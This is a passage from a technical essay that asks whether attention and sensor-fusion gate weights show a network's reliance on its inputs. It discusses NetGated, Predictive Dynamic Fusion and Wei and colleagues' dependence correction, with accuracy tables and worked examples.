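However, removing the other state also has a larger effect, 0.6 instead of 0.01, and the ratio between the two effects is 9 to 1 in both cases. So easier decision flips are evidence that the weights have more influence, but not necessarily that they rank the inputs better. Removing random states for comparison would help to separate greater influence from better ranking.

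Even distinct hidden states can contain information from neighbouring words. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) addressed this with a word-level training objective that strengthens the connection between each hidden state and the word at its position. If this works, removing a state comes closer to removing the word, and people reading a heat-map usually take the weights to be about words.

In the limiting case, each state contains only its own word, as in Jain and Wallace's simple encoder. That encoder's weights agreed much better with gradients, but it was much worse at answering questions. The similar model in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments did much worse than the LSTM only on the diabetes notes. Making weights readable could therefore reduce performance substantially on tasks where context matters, though a training objective can restrict the states much less than these models do.

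Sparse attention makes a heat-map easier to read but does not by itself make it a more faithful explanation. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* found that sparsity does not tie hidden states more closely to their words. In the "not good" example, if the start token puts all its layer 2 weight on "good" and none on "not", two-fifths of the vector at "good" still comes from "not", so "not" still affects the prediction despite its weight of zero.

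### Teaching a gate which sensors to trust

An early complaint about gates that weight whole sources was that they did not even respond sensibly to broken sensors. Shim, Zhao and colleagues (2019) studied NetGated, a network that computes one gating weight per sensor from all the sensors together, in *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning*. They trained it to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from nine channels of motion data. In two-thirds of the examples, they replaced eight of the nine channels with noise.

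One acceleration channel often had a weight around 0.4 even when it was among the noisy ones, and often had a low weight when it was the only clean channel. So the gate had not learned to track which data were usable, although doing so would have helped the network.

Their remedy gives each source its own small predictor during training. The predictor's loss Lₖ sets a target tₖ for the source's weight wₖ, and the target falls as the loss rises. The whole network then minimises

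L_main + α Σ wₖLₖ + β Σ (wₖ − tₖ)²

where α and β control the strength of the added terms. In one version, a fixed formula turns losses into targets. In another, a small network learns this conversion, under the constraint that a source's target can never rise with its own loss. The extra predictors are unnecessary after training, because the gate has learned to produce suitable weights from the inputs.

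With the fixed formula, the same channel's weight was mostly between 0.06 and 0.10 when the channel was noisy and between 0.33 and 0.45 when it was the only clean one. The weight now reflects data quality clearly better, although Shim and colleagues show the distributions for this channel only. If the nine weights sum to one, as the softmax in the design implies, the eight noisy channels together still had more than half of the total weight when this channel was the only clean one.

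The table gives accuracy in per cent. The second task is to identify which of ten people is driving a car, from 15 measurements.

| Data | No gates | NetGated | Targets from a fixed formula | Learned targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, all channels clean | 94.06 | 94.50 | 95.69 | 96.71 |
| Activities, 1 of 9 clean | 62.06 | 62.90 | 67.09 | 69.63 |
| Drivers, all channels clean | 95.49 | 95.79 | 96.65 | 96.78 |
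| Drivers, 5 of 15 clean | 65.36 | 62.21 | 68.96 | 73.85 |

So the improved weights did not lower accuracy here. But part of the gain comes from the single-source predictors, which share their encoders with the main network and help to train them. Sharing the encoders raised accuracy from the 62.90 in the second row to 65.69 before Shim and colleagues added any targets. In two of the seven settings for the activity data, adding the fixed targets lowered accuracy by almost a point.

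### Passing the single-source test by construction

A gate trained in this way will tend to pass a test that compares its weights with stand-alone errors, because the training rewards that relationship. Passing the test therefore shows that the training worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the weights show reliance.

Sources A, B and C from the discussion of forecast combinations illustrate the difference. A and B share most of their errors. When each source's weight is based on the inverse of its stand-alone error, the combination has an error of 0.628.

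| Source | Stand-alone error | Weight tied to that error | Error without the source, other weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.375 | 0.600 |
| B | 1 | 0.375 | 0.600 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.250 | 0.950 |

The correlation between weight and stand-alone error is −1. Yet removing C, which has the smallest weight, increases the error most. Removing A or B even improves the prediction, because the model had counted their shared information twice. Ranking the sources by how much their removal changes the prediction gives the same order as ranking them by error, so C should have the largest weight by either measure of reliance.

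Shim and colleagues' gates feed further layers, which could compensate for some of this. Their learned targets can also depend on the other sources' losses. But each source's target must never rise as that source's own loss rises, and the objective doesn't measure what happens when a source is missing.

### Weights from predicted confidence

Predictive Dynamic Fusion, the 2024 method of Cao and colleagues, ties the weights even more directly to each source's stand-alone quality. It starts from the covariance theorem, which favours weights that fall when a source's own loss rises. Computing the loss on a new example requires the correct answer, so the model has to predict the loss instead.

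Cao and colleagues found losses hard to predict, because most are close to zero in a trained network. They predict the probability pₘ that source m's classifier gives to the correct class. For two sources m and n, the score that determines m's weight is

sₘ = pₘ + ln pₙ / (ln pₘ + ln pₙ)

The fraction for source m is source n's share of the total predicted loss, so m also gains weight when n's predicted loss rises. Another step lowers the score of the source whose class probabilities are closer to uniform, and softmax turns the scores into weights.

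If the predicted probabilities are 0.9 for a camera and 0.5 for a radar, the scores without the adjustment for uniform probabilities are 1.77 and 0.63, and the weights are 0.76 and 0.24. If fog lowers the camera's probability to 0.5, both weights become 0.5. The scores always lie between 0 and 2, so with two sources, even a completely useless sensor would have a weight of at least 0.12.

On MVSA, a collection of social media posts with text and images, the method classified 79.9% of clean examples correctly, compared with 76.9% for fusion with constant weights. With strong noise, the figures were 63.1% and 55.2%. Cao and colleagues also tested every combination of the method's three components, and all seven versions classified between 79.1% and 79.9% of clean examples correctly. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which weights are right, since quite different rules for the weights led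 to nearly the same performance.

These weights have a clear meaning as a measure of predicted quality, unlike the weights of an ordinary gate. But they do not measure reliance, and the main experiments do not compare them with the effects of removing sources. Scale also remains a problem because a source with a weight of 0.24 can still dominate the output if its classifier produces much larger numbers than the others.

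### Unequal dependence on sources

Wei and colleagues criticise dynamic fusion methods for ignoring that a network can depend more on one source than another before any gate acts. They tested Zhang and Wu's method and others, but not Predictive Dynamic Fusion. The criticism seems to apply to that method too, because nothing in its formula measures how much the network depends on a source.

Wei and colleagues measure a network's dependence on each source by dropping that source, recording how much the class outputs change, and rescaling the results so that they average 1. On recordings of actors expressing emotions, the dependence was about 1.6 for sound and 0.4 for video, whatever the noise level. They define a source's effective contribution as its weight times its dependence, so a gate that gives the video a weight of 0.3 because the image is noisy reduces the video's share of the total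 contribution to about 10%. They call this dual suppression because the network had already learned to use the video too little.

They divide each source's weight by its dependence. They also train an estimator to predict how much noise they have added to the data. With this estimator, the video's weight falls smoothly to almost zero as the noise increases.

On clean recordings, the final weights are about 0.8 for video and 0.2 for sound. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding dependence gives 0.32 for both, so the two sources would contribute equally even though video has four times the weight of sound.

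With noise in half of the sources, the complete method classified 67.5% of the recordings correctly, compared with 64.1% without the correction for dependence. These results are difficult to compare with those of Cao and colleagues, because the two papers report different accuracies for Zhang and Wu's method on the same clean recordings (66.9% and 63.0%).

The dependence values, 1.6 and 0.4, come much closer to showing reliance than the weights do, because they directly measure the effect of removing a source. Calculating them takes one additional pass through the fusion layers for each source. Wei and colleagues also train the network to make predictions from each source alone, so it has already been trained with sources missing when they measure the effect of removing one.
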